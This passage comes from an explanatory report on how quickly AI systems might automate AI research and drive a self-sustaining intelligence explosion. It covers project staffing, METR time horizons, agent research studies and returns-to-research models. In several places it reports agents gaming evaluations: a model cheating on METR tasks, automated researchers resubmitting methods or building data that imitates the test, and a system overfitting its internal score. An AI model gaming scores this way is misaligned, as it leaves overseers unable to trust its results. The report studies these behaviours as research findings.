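| Building a team | about 10 months before work on the data centre | already had one | already had one |
| Getting chips | 122 days | done alongside design and trials | already had a cluster |
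| Design and trials | – | 2 months of design, then smaller models for 30 and 45 days | on models of up to 7 billion parameters |
| Pre-training | up to 4 months | 33 days | 47 days |
| Training before first release | about 6 weeks | – | 9 days |
| Training afterwards | continued | about a month planned | 21 days on 224 chips |

Only xAI had to start by hiring, so its ten months are the best available guide to how long hiring takes. The comparison is imperfect because xAI was already training earlier models during that time, and Musk could attract people an unknown founder couldn't.

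Securing chips can delay everything else. Arcee had only 64 H100s before the project, and Atkins said it took "quite a while" to get the large cluster. Once Arcee had a date for the cluster, it scheduled the two smaller models around it. Without breaks between them, Arcee's stages would have taken about five and a half months, which leaves almost no time for a second attempt. Building a data centre on empty land would probably add more than a year.

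Less is publicly known about experiments than about any other stage. The 56 days for Olmo 3 don't include developing its recipe on smaller models. Ai2 also learned a great deal from Olmo 2, which had the same number of parameters but scored only 1% on AIME 2025. Most of Olmo 3's improvement on that score probably came from training it to reason at length.

Post-training no longer has a natural stopping point. INTELLECT-3's scores were still rising when its developers stopped training it. Arcee called its first release a preview because it wanted another month of reinforcement learning. Ai2 continued its best run for three weeks after its own initial release.

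### How far open models trail closed ones

By Epoch AI's measure, the best open-weight (freely downloadable) models in 2026 reached a given level of ability about four months after the best closed ones did. This is consistent with DeepSeek's own estimate that V4-Pro was three to six months behind.

In April 2026, Epoch AI described the lag as roughly constant, although the gap in training compute had grown. But Tang Jie, the head of Z.ai, has said the gap between American and Chinese AI may be widening. Leading laboratories could also pull ahead by using their best models in their own research, since they can run more copies of them than a competitor with fewer chips could run of its own.

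A new team might need more than four months to catch up with the closed models, even if DeepSeek and Alibaba lag by only four. Those two already have staff, code and data when a closed model comes out, and they may be halfway through a similar project. Arcee, a small but competent team, needed six months and finished about six months behind GLM-4.5. If GLM-4.5 was about four months behind the closed models, Arcee finished about ten months behind them.

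### How many person-years

A person-year is the work of one person for one year. These estimates are for three projects of increasing difficulty:

| Project | Full-time staff | Duration | Person-years | Middle estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat GPT-4 with OpenAI's present code and data | 5–10 | 3–12 months | 1–10 | 3.5 |
| Build a strong open model from public knowledge | 20–40 | 6–12 months | 10–40 | 20 |
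| Match the present frontier | 100–500 | 1–2 years | 100–1,000 | 340 |

The staff figure for GPT-4 comes from OpenAI, which said five to ten people could retrain it. OpenAI didn't say how long this would take, so the range of three to twelve months is an assumption. The lower end matches OPT-175B, which five engineers worked on for three months. The middle estimate is seven people for six months, which would cost $1.2 million at Cottier and colleagues' typical figure of $330,000 per person per year. About 7,300 H100s running at 35% utilisation could do the training in 90 days, which would cost about $32 million at $2 per chip-hour.

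For the open model, the lower end is based on Arcee, whose 13 people worked for six months (6.5 person-years), plus an assumed seven person-years from Prime Intellect and DatologyAI together. The upper end is based on Ai2. Counting its 30 core contributors as full time and the other 37 authors at a fifth of their time gives about 37 people, and a year is a generous allowance for the project. The middle estimate is 30 people for eight months. These estimates are for staff who have trained a smaller model before and are building one like Trinity Large or Olmo 3. Matching the best open models would take more work.

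The estimate for the frontier is the least certain. It assumes that the "hundreds of people" who worked on GPT-4.5 were 200 to 500 people who gave between half and all of their time. The GPT-4.5 project lasted about two years, but a newcomer that copies known methods might need only one. The middle estimate assumes 300 people working at three-quarters of their time for 18 months, close to the 19 months that xAI took to release Grok 3. At $330,000 per person-year, their work would cost about $110 million. At 2026 salaries, it would cost perhaps several times that much.

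The true number could be higher, because frontier models now need far more reinforcement learning than GPT-4.5 did, and that requires people to build practice tasks. It could also be lower if AI systems do much of the programming. All three estimates exclude the people who run the data centre and those who wrote the public software.

More staff can't shorten every stage. A 90-day training run takes 90 days whether the team has 30 people or 300, unless the project gets more chips. Other developers also keep improving their models in the meantime, so a project that takes 18 months to match today's best model would end up with one that is 18 months out of date. To catch up, it has to aim for a level that nobody has reached yet.

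## How much AI research present models can do

A project could save some of those person-years by handing work to AI systems, but a self-sustaining loop needs its first system to do nearly all the research that leads to the next one. Most tests of how well AI systems do AI research use agents. An agent is a language model that works in repeated steps, using tools such as a command line and a web browser and reading the result of each step before taking the next.

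### Time horizons

METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of the tasks a model can complete. It pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. An AI agent then tries each task six times. The model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human time, at which METR expects it to succeed half the time. The horizon measures difficulty, and agents usually finish several times faster than people, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

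To find the horizon, METR fits an S-shaped curve to the results. With task lengths on a logarithmic scale, the curve has this form:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^b)

Here t is the length of the task, h is the 50% horizon, and b sets how sharply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. For Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that METR added to its chart in May 2026, h was at least 16 hours. The 80% horizon was much shorter, at about three hours, or four according to Naam in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. If the two horizons were exactly 16 and 4 hours, b would be 1. The model would then complete 94% of one-hour tasks and 29% of forty-hour tasks, but reach 99% only on tasks of about ten minutes or less. The ten-minute figure is only an illustration, because METR doesn't have enough short, fault-free tasks to measure a 99% horizon. But it suggests how often a long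 chain of research steps might go wrong if nobody checked it.

METR can only say "at least" 16 hours because it had almost no tasks longer than that. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that only 5 of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, so one extra success changes the success rate on those tasks by 20 percentage points. Cheating makes the estimates even more uncertain. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the model cheated on some tasks. Its horizon was about 11 hours if those attempts counted as failures, 71 hours if METR left them out, and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. METR considered none of these figures robust.

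METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), includes much longer tasks and some more open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays press reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon, the length of task models can complete, doubles every 3.6 months. That rate fits the older data. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues, 2025) put the horizon of OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes. Getting from there to 40 hours takes about four and a half doublings, and o3 and GPT-6 Astra came out less than 17 months apart, which makes one doubling about every 3.7 months.

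The comparison is rough because METR changed its tasks in between. METR (2026) reported that an earlier change of tasks raised GPT-5's horizon by 55% and lowered those of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57%. Still, such changes are far too small to explain the growth. If the growth continued at the same rate, the horizon would reach three months of work (about 500 working hours) about 13 months after GPT-6 Astra. Chan and colleagues cite tentative extrapolations in which AI systems automate months-long research projects somewhat later, by mid-2028.

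A model with a horizon of one week can't necessarily do a week of a researcher's work. METR's standard tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. METR compares the people who do them to new hires or freelancers who don't know the project. Naam mentions an estimate that an expert in the field could be up to ten times as fast. Automatic scoring also passes work that people would reject. A study listed in METR's *Notes* found that the people in charge of software projects would have rejected about half of the code changes that had passed a benchmark's tests.

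### Tasks inside AI companies

In September 2026 OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had an "automated research intern". The company defines this as a system that does well-defined research tasks that would each take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct the work and set the priorities. But people still had to step in on over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026).

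An agent that sometimes needs a person's help can still be very useful to a company. If a researcher spends ten minutes putting it back on course and it then finishes a day's work, she has saved most of the day. Without her help, the task would have failed, which is a serious problem for a system that is supposed to work without people. Even when people are available, waiting for them slows the work. An agent ten times as fast as a person finishes an eight-hour task in 48 minutes, so if it waits half an hour for help, it spends more than a third of the total time waiting.

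Naam uses data from OpenAI and Google to argue that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what models can do in real research. He calculates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. The task lengths he extrapolates from benchmarks for the same success rate are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. His OpenAI figure already allows for ambiguous requests, impossible tasks and faulty tools.

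Much of the gap may arise because the companies and METR measure time differently. If the companies count the time their own experts would need, and those experts are ten times as fast as METR's contractors, the 33-fold gap shrinks to about 3-fold. The rest could easily come from real work being messier than a benchmark, as METR has always said. So Naam is too harsh on the charts in his title, but he is right that nobody should read "one week" as a week of a laboratory's own work.

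More impressively, Anthropic reports that AI systems completed 26% of its research and development work in August 2026 with only high-level human supervision. Like OpenAI, it was assessing itself.

### Agents that improve other models

Agents do best when a program can score every attempt. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 try to correct ten faults in small open models, such as deception, agreeing with a user's mistakes and giving in to disguised harmful requests. For each fault, four agents surveyed the published research, then five others worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each of the five proposed a training method, wrote a short paper on it, and trained the model for about half an hour on a single chip. A separate program scored the result, and the agents could see each other's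 scores and reuse each other's code. They weren't allowed to train on a stronger model's outputs, which would have let them copy its good behaviour.

The method's score on each benchmark was the percentage it closed of the gap between the untrained model's result and a perfect one. The program then took the geometric mean of the scores on three to five benchmarks. With two benchmarks, closing 81% of the gap on one and 25% on the other would give √(0.81 × 0.25) = 45%. Making no progress on one of them would give zero, so an agent couldn't get a high score by training for a single test.

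For all ten faults, the best method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The improvements carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large. For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers each spent up to eight hours on a proposal of their own. Their proposals covered seven of the faults, and the agents found a better method for all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Starting the agents from the researchers' ideas didn't improve the results. An agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a researcher.

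Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the contest was uneven. The human researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result came from the best of about 150 methods. If all 150 had been equally good, chance alone would have put the highest score about two and a half standard deviations above the average. The results on the unseen benchmarks are better evidence that the methods work, although they only show an improvement over no training.

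People had also chosen the faults, the benchmarks and the rules. This mattered a great deal because agents that worked towards only one benchmark didn't find methods that worked elsewhere. The monitoring caught agents cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 runs. Some resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance, and others built training data that imitated the test.

Shi, He and colleagues (2026), in *A-Evolve-Training*, gave agents a larger job. Their system at Amazon post-trained a 30-billion-parameter Nvidia model for a public competition in logic puzzles, over four rounds that took several weeks. Each round used eight identical agents. One repeated the basic recipe to show how much scores varied by chance, and the other seven each tried a different kind of change. Another agent then read the results and rewrote the instructions for the next round. (The team had first tried separate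 agents for data, training and evaluation, like the departments of a laboratory, but unnoticed variations passed from one to the next and spoiled the comparisons.)

The model's competition score rose from 0.80 to 0.86, compared with 0.87 for the best human entry. That put it eighth among roughly 4,000 entries at the start of June 2026.

In the third round, the system's internal test score rose from 0.84 to 0.93, mostly because the agents had found a way to do well on equation puzzles, but the competition score hardly changed. For the fourth round, the system stopped trying to raise the internal score and looked for changes that might improve the competition score. The internal score fell to 0.89 and the competition score rose by 0.01.

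Shi and colleagues call this a discovery because the system detected that its own measure had become misleading. But people had written the coordinating agent's permanent instructions to treat the competition score as the authority and watch the gap between the two scores. They had also built and checked the code that every agent started from. A gain of 0.01 could be luck, and the team ran the campaign only once. The system could also see the public competition scores between rounds, so it may have adapted to them somewhat. The experiment does show that agents can carry out a long series of post-training runs on a fairly large model. The team later used the same system on models with 120 billion and 550 billion parameters, but had no human results to compare with.

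Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports results from a test of engineering skill in which a model has to make a piece of training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026.

Mythos Preview's 52-fold speedup depends on how slow the code was to begin with, so it doesn't show that the model could make AI research, or even a real training run, 52 times as fast. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B at 38% to 43% of its chips' peak speed, so even perfect code could have done the same arithmetic on the same chips at most 1 ÷ 0.38 ≈ 2.6 times as fast. The gain is also limited when the faster code is only part of a program. If one operation takes 10% of the running time, making it 52 times as fast shortens the total by slightly less than 10%. Faster code also leaves researchers with the work of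 deciding what to train.

*AlphaEvolve*, which Google DeepMind presented in 2025, also depends on automatic scoring. A language model proposes changes to a program, a test scores each new version, and the better versions become the starting points for further changes. Somebody has to supply a suitable test for each problem. According to Shi and colleagues, the system has worked on scheduling and low-level chip code, and found a faster way to multiply matrices. Matrix multiplication makes up most of the arithmetic in training a language model, so such a system can in principle speed up the training of its successor.

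### Unpublished research questions

Many research questions have no such test. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on two of them. Each was the central question of a paper that had been submitted to the NeurIPS conference but wasn't yet public, so the agents couldn't look up the answer. One was how to describe and control the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect that the data reaching a model for tables no longer resembles the data it was built for. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for model use, and money for chips. The researchers who had written the papers then graded the agents' work as they would for the conference.

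They gave one paper 2 out of 6 and the other 1, both clear rejections, but had no complaints about the engineering. The agents had surveyed the literature, repaired crashing servers and run hundreds of experiments. People had stepped in only to fix a bug in the agent software, extend the deadline by a day and ask for a more readable text. The agents' first hypotheses were also sensible and resembled the authors' own early ideas.

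The agents' work went wrong after those hypotheses did badly in small, weak tests. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other agent dropped six approaches within 14 hours, then used the remaining days to argue that no good detector could exist. Viet Nguyen, one of the original authors, called that conclusion "a huge leap".

The agents also had a reviewing program, which rejected every draft over fifteen rounds of revision. It raised many of the same problems as the human reviewers later did, but mixed them with minor ones. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Neither started again with a better design, although both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. A repeat of one experiment, using GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software, went wrong in much the same way, except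 that this agent spent its whole $3,000 budget in just over two days.

Two questions are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI system had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach. The original researchers had worked for months, while the agents had six days. Members of the core team were also known to doubt that runaway self-improvement is close, which they acknowledge. A NeurIPS rejection isn't always a sign of bad research, since the conference's own experiments suggest that about half of the accepted papers would be rejected if it repeated the review, but these papers weren't near the borderline. Before the experiment, twelve of the study's collaborators estimated the chance that the agents would earn at least a weak acceptance. Their median estimate was 30%, so the failure was not very surprising.

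METR found a similar weakness in its November update. It asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff considered none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The best result in the models' favor is from 2025, when the AI Scientist-v2 system submitted three papers to a conference workshop and one scored above the threshold for acceptance. Workshops generally have a lower standard than the main conference, and with one success in three, someone would still have to sort through a lot of failed work.

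These failures matter for self-improvement only if AI progress depends on this kind of research. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much of that progress does. Agents like those of Chen and colleagues could probably contribute a lot if most progress came from thousands of small improvements to known scores. They would be less useful for finding something like reasoning models, which small trials would probably have missed.

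### Which steps still need people

Taken together, the tests suggest this division of the work in a training project:

| Step | What present models can do |
|---|---|
| Survey research, write and repair code, run small experiments | Work alone for days |
| Improve a known score by changing data or training methods | Work alone once people have built the test and guarded it against cheating |
| Post-train a model of about 30 billion parameters | Work alone from code that people have prepared, in one published case |
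| Company research tasks of several hours | Often need help |
| Choose questions and change direction | Offer good first ideas, but recover badly when these fail |
| Judge open-ended results | Find many faults, but weigh them badly |
| Run the largest training runs | No published test |

Models may be better at choosing questions than the failed papers suggest. Chan and colleagues cite studies in which models sometimes beat experts at predicting which research ideas would work. A laboratory could use models to rank a long list of proposals. But ranking proposals is easier than noticing, partway through a project, that its question needs to change.

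Bad judgement of results is more dangerous in a loop without people, because each system would build on the mistakes of the last. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that automated safety research could look convincing while containing systematic errors that both people and agents miss. Errors in research on making models more capable are probably easier to find, since a method that doesn't work should eventually produce a disappointing model, but by then the project may have used months of computing time on it. An AI reviewer could help, but Kirgis and colleagues couldn't tell how good theirs was, because it rejected two bad papers but might have rejected good ones too.

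There is hardly any public evidence about how much AI research models can do on the largest training runs. OpenAI said in July 2026 that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped to post-train a smaller model and saved its researchers several weeks, but Kirgis and colleagues point out that the 81-page document on the model's safety and abilities doesn't mention this. The successful agents also relied on trying many methods that each took little computing. Chen and colleagues' agents could try 150 methods using about 75 chip-hours of training, while a single run the size of Grok 4's takes about 400 million chip-hours, so nobody can do 150 runs of that size and keep the best.

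Somebody therefore has to use small trials to decide what to run, and work out what is wrong when the large run behaves differently from the trials. Software already restarts a run after a routine crash, and agents could take over more of the monitoring. Unusual faults are harder to diagnose. Chan and colleagues report that GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's debugging problems, which experienced researchers can solve in hours or days. Idle chips cost so much at this scale that a developer has good reason to keep experienced researchers available, even if a model can do most of their work.

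## The feedback loop when the number of chips is fixed

Suppose that AI systems could also do the research that still needs people. Each better method they found would let the same chips do more or better research, which would speed up the search for the next one. But the next one would also be harder to find, because they would already have found the easier ones. Whether progress speeds up depends on which effect is stronger.

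### How many AI researchers the chips could run

A simple formula gives the number of AI workers:

workers = fleet speed ÷ (FLOP per token × tokens per second per worker)

Fleet speed is the combined peak speed of the chips. Running a model takes about 2 FLOP per active parameter for each token. Take OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025, which had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at 10^15 FLOP per second each, and a model with 100 billion active parameters, about twice as many as DeepSeek-V4-Pro. (The 100 billion is a guess, since the leading American companies don't publish the size of their models.) If each worker writes 15 tokens a second, or about ten words:

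1.7 × 10^21 ÷ (2 × 10^11 × 15) ≈ 570 million workers

The real number would be far lower than this upper bound. A chip generates text at close to its peak speed only if it runs many workers at once, but each worker takes up memory, because the model stores intermediate results for all the text that the worker has read. If these results hypothetically filled 5 gigabytes per worker, then even if the model's parameters took no space, an H100's 80 gigabytes would hold at most 16 workers, and the whole fleet could run about 27 million. Some chips would also be needed to serve customers and run experiments, which would leave fewer for the workers.

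Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) gives a much lower figure, but it counts only the chips for one training run, not a company's whole fleet. It estimates that the computing power used to train a frontier model could run "probably hundreds of thousands" of copies at about ten words a second. About 22,000 H100s could have trained one of the best models of early 2025 in 90 days. At 10% utilisation, the formula gives 730,000 workers for that many chips, which agrees fairly well with the paper's estimate.

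A worker in this sense may not do as much as one researcher. Eth and Davidson point out that the first systems able to do all AI research might have to think for thousands of seconds to produce as much as an expert does in one second. If the ratio were 1,000 to one, 27 million workers would do the work of 27,000 experts. At 10,000 to one, they would do the work of 2,700, which is still more than the hundreds of people who worked on GPT-4.5.

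### When the loop speeds up

Eth and Davidson explain the loop with imaginary AI researchers that each write one paper a month. At first the chips can run only one researcher, and two papers are enough to double its efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months. If the one after that takes 18 papers, four researchers need four and a half months. Each doubling then takes longer than the last, even though the number of researchers doubles every time.

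Now suppose that the second doubling takes only three papers. Two researchers finish these in a month and a half. If the number of papers needed for each doubling keeps growing at that rate, the next doubling takes just over a month. The loop speeds up whenever each doubling takes less than twice as much research as the one before.

The returns to research, r, express the same condition in one number. Let S be software efficiency and E the total research effort so far, and suppose that S grows in proportion to E^r. To double S, E has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), so the research needed for each doubling is 2^(1/r) times as much as for the last. The labour available has meanwhile doubled. Dividing one by the other gives:

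time for a doubling ÷ time for the previous one = 2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

When r is exactly 1, every doubling of efficiency takes the same time. When r is 1.2, each doubling takes 0.891 times as long as the last, so if the first takes six months, the next three take 5.3, 4.8 and 4.2 months. The total time stays below 6 ÷ (1 − 0.891) ≈ 55 months however many doublings there are, so in the model efficiency becomes infinite at that point. When r is 0.7, each doubling takes 1.35 times as long as the last, so progress keeps slowing.

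With a first doubling of six months, the number of doublings completed is:

| Time since the start | r = 1.2 | r = 1 | r = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2.1 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| 2 years | 5.0 | 4.0 | 2.9 |
| 4 years | 17.8 | 8.0 | 4.5 |

After four years, efficiency has grown more than 200,000-fold in the first case and about 22-fold in the last. After one year the cases hardly differ, so an outside observer might not be able to tell them apart. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, finds the same in a different model. A loop that has only just become self-amplifying looks much like ordinary acceleration. More chips or more staff can also speed up progress, so fast progress doesn't prove that the loop is self-amplifying.

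A feedback loop that is slowing down can still be fast for a while. If full automation cut the first doubling to one month, software would still improve about 30-fold in a little under a year with an r of 0.7. By Eth and Davidson's rough comparison, leading AI systems now improve at a similar yearly rate, but that rate combines gains from software, chips and spending.

### Measuring the returns to research

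Nobody has to wait for automated researchers to estimate r, because human research has returns too. When efficiency and research effort both grow steadily, r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. For algorithms in general, one study found a typical efficiency gain of 28% a year on problems with large amounts of data. The number of American programmers and computer science graduates grew by about 7% a year. Dividing 28 by 7 gives an r of about 4, though Eth and Davidson put little trust in this figure. They also collected Epoch AI's estimates for narrower fields:

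| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Reinforcement learning (how much practice data it needs) | 1.6 |
| Solving logic problems | 3.5 |
| Linear programming, a method of optimisation | 1.1 |

Eth and Davidson consider the estimate of r for image recognition the most relevant. It uses the number of researchers in the field to measure effort, and ranges from 0.8 to 2.4. They raise it to between 1 and 4 because it leaves out post-training and new abilities, each of which might double r. But the researchers behind these gains got more chips every year, and a project with a fixed number wouldn't get more, so Eth and Davidson lower their best guess to between 0.5 and 2.

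Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) gets to a single figure in steps:

| Step | Running estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Start from image recognition | 1.4 |
| Count the gain in ability from more efficient training | 2.8 |
| Add post-training | 4 |
| Remove the growth in compute for experiments | 3 |
| Remove the easy gains that come with each new scale of hardware | 1.7 |
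| Allow for improvements that people will have found by 2030 | 1.2 |

Most of these steps are judgements. For example, the second assumes that doubling training efficiency is worth two doublings in the number of copies. Forethought chose two because estimates are about 1.7 from small machine-learning experiments and about 2.5 from studies of human productivity. Using 1.7 instead, with every other step unchanged, would make the final figure almost exactly 1. Forethought's range of 0.4 to 3.6 reflects current knowledge better than the single figure of 1.2.

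Ho and Whitfill's estimate of r for language models is somewhat higher, at 1.89 with a range of 1.07 to 3.21, as reported in Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026). Like the other estimates, it comes from a period when the supply of chips was growing quickly.

### The objection that research gets harder too fast

Thorstad, Naam and the AI researcher François Chollet doubt that an intelligence explosion will happen, because they think research gets harder faster than researchers get better. In the formula, they expect r to be less than 1. There is plenty of evidence that research gets harder. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites work on industries from agriculture to semiconductors, where steady progress has required more and more research effort. Past progress in software looks similar, since better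 software has not by itself made progress accelerate.

The usual reply is that better seeds don't produce more crop scientists, whereas better AI software would produce more AI researchers. With an r of 1.2, each doubling takes 1.8 times as much research as the last, but progress still accelerates because each doubling also doubles the AI workforce. Progress would slow only if each doubling took more than twice as much research as the last.

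Semiconductors would pass this test easily, even though they are a standard example of research getting harder. Historically, the cost of computing halved about seven times for each doubling of cumulative research spending. For AI chips, it halved about five times per doubling between 2006 and 2022. Eth and Davidson cite these figures but think they may be somewhat too high. The economy as a whole would fail the test because income per person has grown more slowly than research effort. Chess programs would probably fail too.

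The objection could therefore still be right about AI. Its supporters would have to show that r is below 1 when the number of chips is fixed, and current estimates are too uncertain to show whether it is above or below 1. All of them also depend on the assumption that doubling the efficiency of software doubles the useful research labour it supplies, which may not be true.

### Forethought's forecast

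Forethought used its estimates to simulate what would happen after AI had taken over all AI research. It assumed that 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast, replace each human researcher, so research labour grows 900-fold. Progress speeds up much less than that, because many researchers working at once duplicate each other's efforts and share the same chips for experiments. In one calculation, having 30 times as many researchers makes software progress 2.8 times as fast, and having them think 30 times as fast multiplies that by another 5.5, so progress is about 15 times as fast overall. After comparing several estimates, Forethought chose a range of 2 to 32 for the overall speed-up, with 8 in the middle.

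The same effects weaken the later rounds. Doubling the labour doubles the research done per month in the simple formula, but in Forethought's middle case it speeds up progress by a factor of only 2^0.3 ≈ 1.23. The ratio of each doubling time to the one before then becomes 2^(0.3 × (1/r − 1)). With an r of 1.2, each doubling takes 0.97 times as long as the last instead of 0.89. If the first one takes six months, the model's limit moves from 55 months to almost 15 years. Progress still accelerates whenever r is above 1, but very gradually.

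Forethought ran the simulation many times with values drawn from its ranges. In about 60% of the runs, more than three years of AI progress happened within one year, and in about 20%, more than ten years of progress did. In about 40%, three years of progress happened within four months. Three years is roughly the time between GPT-2 and the first version of ChatGPT. Forethought thinks progress averaged over a year will not be 30 times as fast as now unless AI development switches to a very different kind of method.

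These percentages assume that AI can already do all the research and that nobody pauses the work to check its safety or legality. Much of the predicted speed comes from the initial jump rather than from the loop. An eightfold jump with no further acceleration would bring eight years of software progress in one year. Forethought attributes half of past AI progress to software and half to chips, so it would count this as four years of overall AI progress. The 60% is therefore not the probability of a self-sustaining loop, although Forethought gives about the same probability that progress would accelerate at first. It calls the exercise a back-of-the-envelope calculation.

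### What ends the rise

Software on a fixed set of chips can't improve forever. For example, no program will make a pocket calculator perform as well as an expert. Forethought guesses that when AI first takes over AI research, training could still become between 10^6 and 10^16 times as efficient.

Forethought's guess starts from the human brain, which performs the equivalent of about 10^24 FLOP while a person grows up and learns. If training the first fully automated AI researcher takes 10^28 FLOP, training could become 10,000 times more efficient before AI learns as efficiently as people do. Forethought then multiplies this by 10^4 to 10^10 because AI could learn better than people in several ways. A brain sees little data for its size, people spend much of their time on things unrelated to their work, and brain cells send signals slowly. Most of these factors are guesses. The largest measured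 gain Forethought mentions, for training a model as good as GPT-2, was about 100-fold in three years.

In the simulation, r falls steadily as software approaches the limit and reaches zero there. If r starts at 1.2, it drops below 1 after a sixth of the doublings needed to reach the limit. With a limit in the middle of Forethought's range, that happens once software efficiency has grown about 70-fold. From then on each doubling takes longer than the last, so a loop that is self-sustaining at first may not stay that way for long. Forethought admits that r could fall much sooner or hardly fall until software is close to the limit.

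Some parts of the software may reach their limits much earlier. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of low-level chip code that runs at 50% of the maximum speed and so can only get twice as fast. They also consider a process with two parts that each use half of the compute. If AI can improve only one part, even perfecting it would only double overall efficiency. They call the result a growth spurt, in which progress would be rapid until the part that AI can't improve takes up nearly all the compute. A long acceleration would require AI to improve every important part of training.

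### How long each round takes

The simple model reaches infinity after 55 months because it treats progress as continuous, with every small gain immediately helping to produce the next. In practice, a laboratory often has to train a new model before it can benefit from a better method. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord calls the time taken by one round of the loop the generation time. Growth can become infinite within a finite time only if the generation time shrinks rapidly towards zero, because otherwise only a finite number of rounds can finish before any given date.

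Ability can still grow extremely fast with a fixed generation time. Suppose ability starts at 1 and each round adds the square of the current level. Ability then rises to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and about 3.3 million in five rounds, which take 15 months at three months each. Even if the generation time shrinks, ability may not become infinite in a finite time. If the rounds take 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 of a year and so on, their total length still grows without limit.

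Training time matters even before progress gets close to infinitely fast. In the example with an r of 1.2 and a first doubling of six months, the seventh doubling takes three months, about as long as a large training run. To go faster after that, a laboratory has to train its models in less time or get more than one doubling out of each run. Eth and Davidson expect it to use some of its efficiency gains to shorten runs. If training becomes 30 times as efficient, for instance, the laboratory could cut a two-month run to a third of its length and use the remaining tenfold gain to train a better model. Some improvements, such as better tools and instructions for an existing model, need no new training run.

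When Forethought added training time to its simulation in this way, the chance of three years of progress happening in one hardly changed. Ord still expects generation times to reach a minimum at some point. According to Burtsev, if each improvement then leads to others worth 1.5 times as much, and one cycle takes six months, the effect can grow at most 1.5-fold every six months, however many researchers there are.

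Ord's result means that a project can't take a date like "55 months" from the formula and expect extraordinary abilities to arrive just before then. It doesn't refute forecasts made by people in the field, since he doubts that any of them believe in literally infinite growth.

### Efficiency and the tasks left to people

Ord also notes that these models describe an explosion of AI labour rather than of intelligence. Tadepalli has a similar concern. If only the amount of labour mattered, enough first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models, and Tadepalli finds this implausible.

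In his model, research consists of many tasks, and AI can do only some of them. Efficiency is how much work the chips do on the tasks AI can do. Capability is the share of all tasks AI can do. The loop sustains itself only if both improve fast enough, and neither can make up for the other.

The reason is that the tasks depend on each other, so doing more of one is a poor substitute for doing another. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is low when one input can't easily replace another. Tadepalli uses 0.61. At that value, if AI can do half of the tasks, even unlimited AI labour raises research output only about 6-fold, because people still have to do the other half. If AI can do 90% of the tasks, the maximum is about 370-fold. Greater efficiency can't raise this maximum, but greater capability can, by letting AI do more of the tasks. It doesn't supply any more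 AI labour, though, so the same chips have to cover more tasks.

Tadepalli calculates a separate r for each, and both have to be above 1. For efficiency, he estimates that the work AI does per unit of compute has grown about 2.5-fold a year, and the staff of leading laboratories about 2.4-fold. On a logarithmic scale, the ratio of these growth rates is 0.92 ÷ 0.86 = 1.07, just above the threshold.

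He measures capability with METR's time horizons, which have doubled about every 131 days since 2023. He attributes 46% of that growth to software. From the lengths of METR's tasks, he works out that each doubling of the horizon lets AI do about 60% of the work that only people could do before. This gives an r of 3.45, well above the threshold.

Both estimates are very uncertain, with 95% intervals of 0.45 to 2.52 for efficiency and 0.60 to 8.22 for capability. Both were above 1 in 49% of 200,000 simulated cases. Tadepalli says the data are too poor to treat this share as the probability of an intelligence explosion. He has more confidence in the finding that efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of cases.

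Both of his central estimates may be too high. A longer time horizon on METR's tasks may not correct the poor judgement that Kirgis and colleagues found in their agents. The efficiency figure counts only staff as research effort, although the compute for experiments has grown too. If compute made up half of the effort and grew 3.3-fold a year, like the world's stock of AI chips, the efficiency figure would be about 0.9.

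### How strong the loop is now

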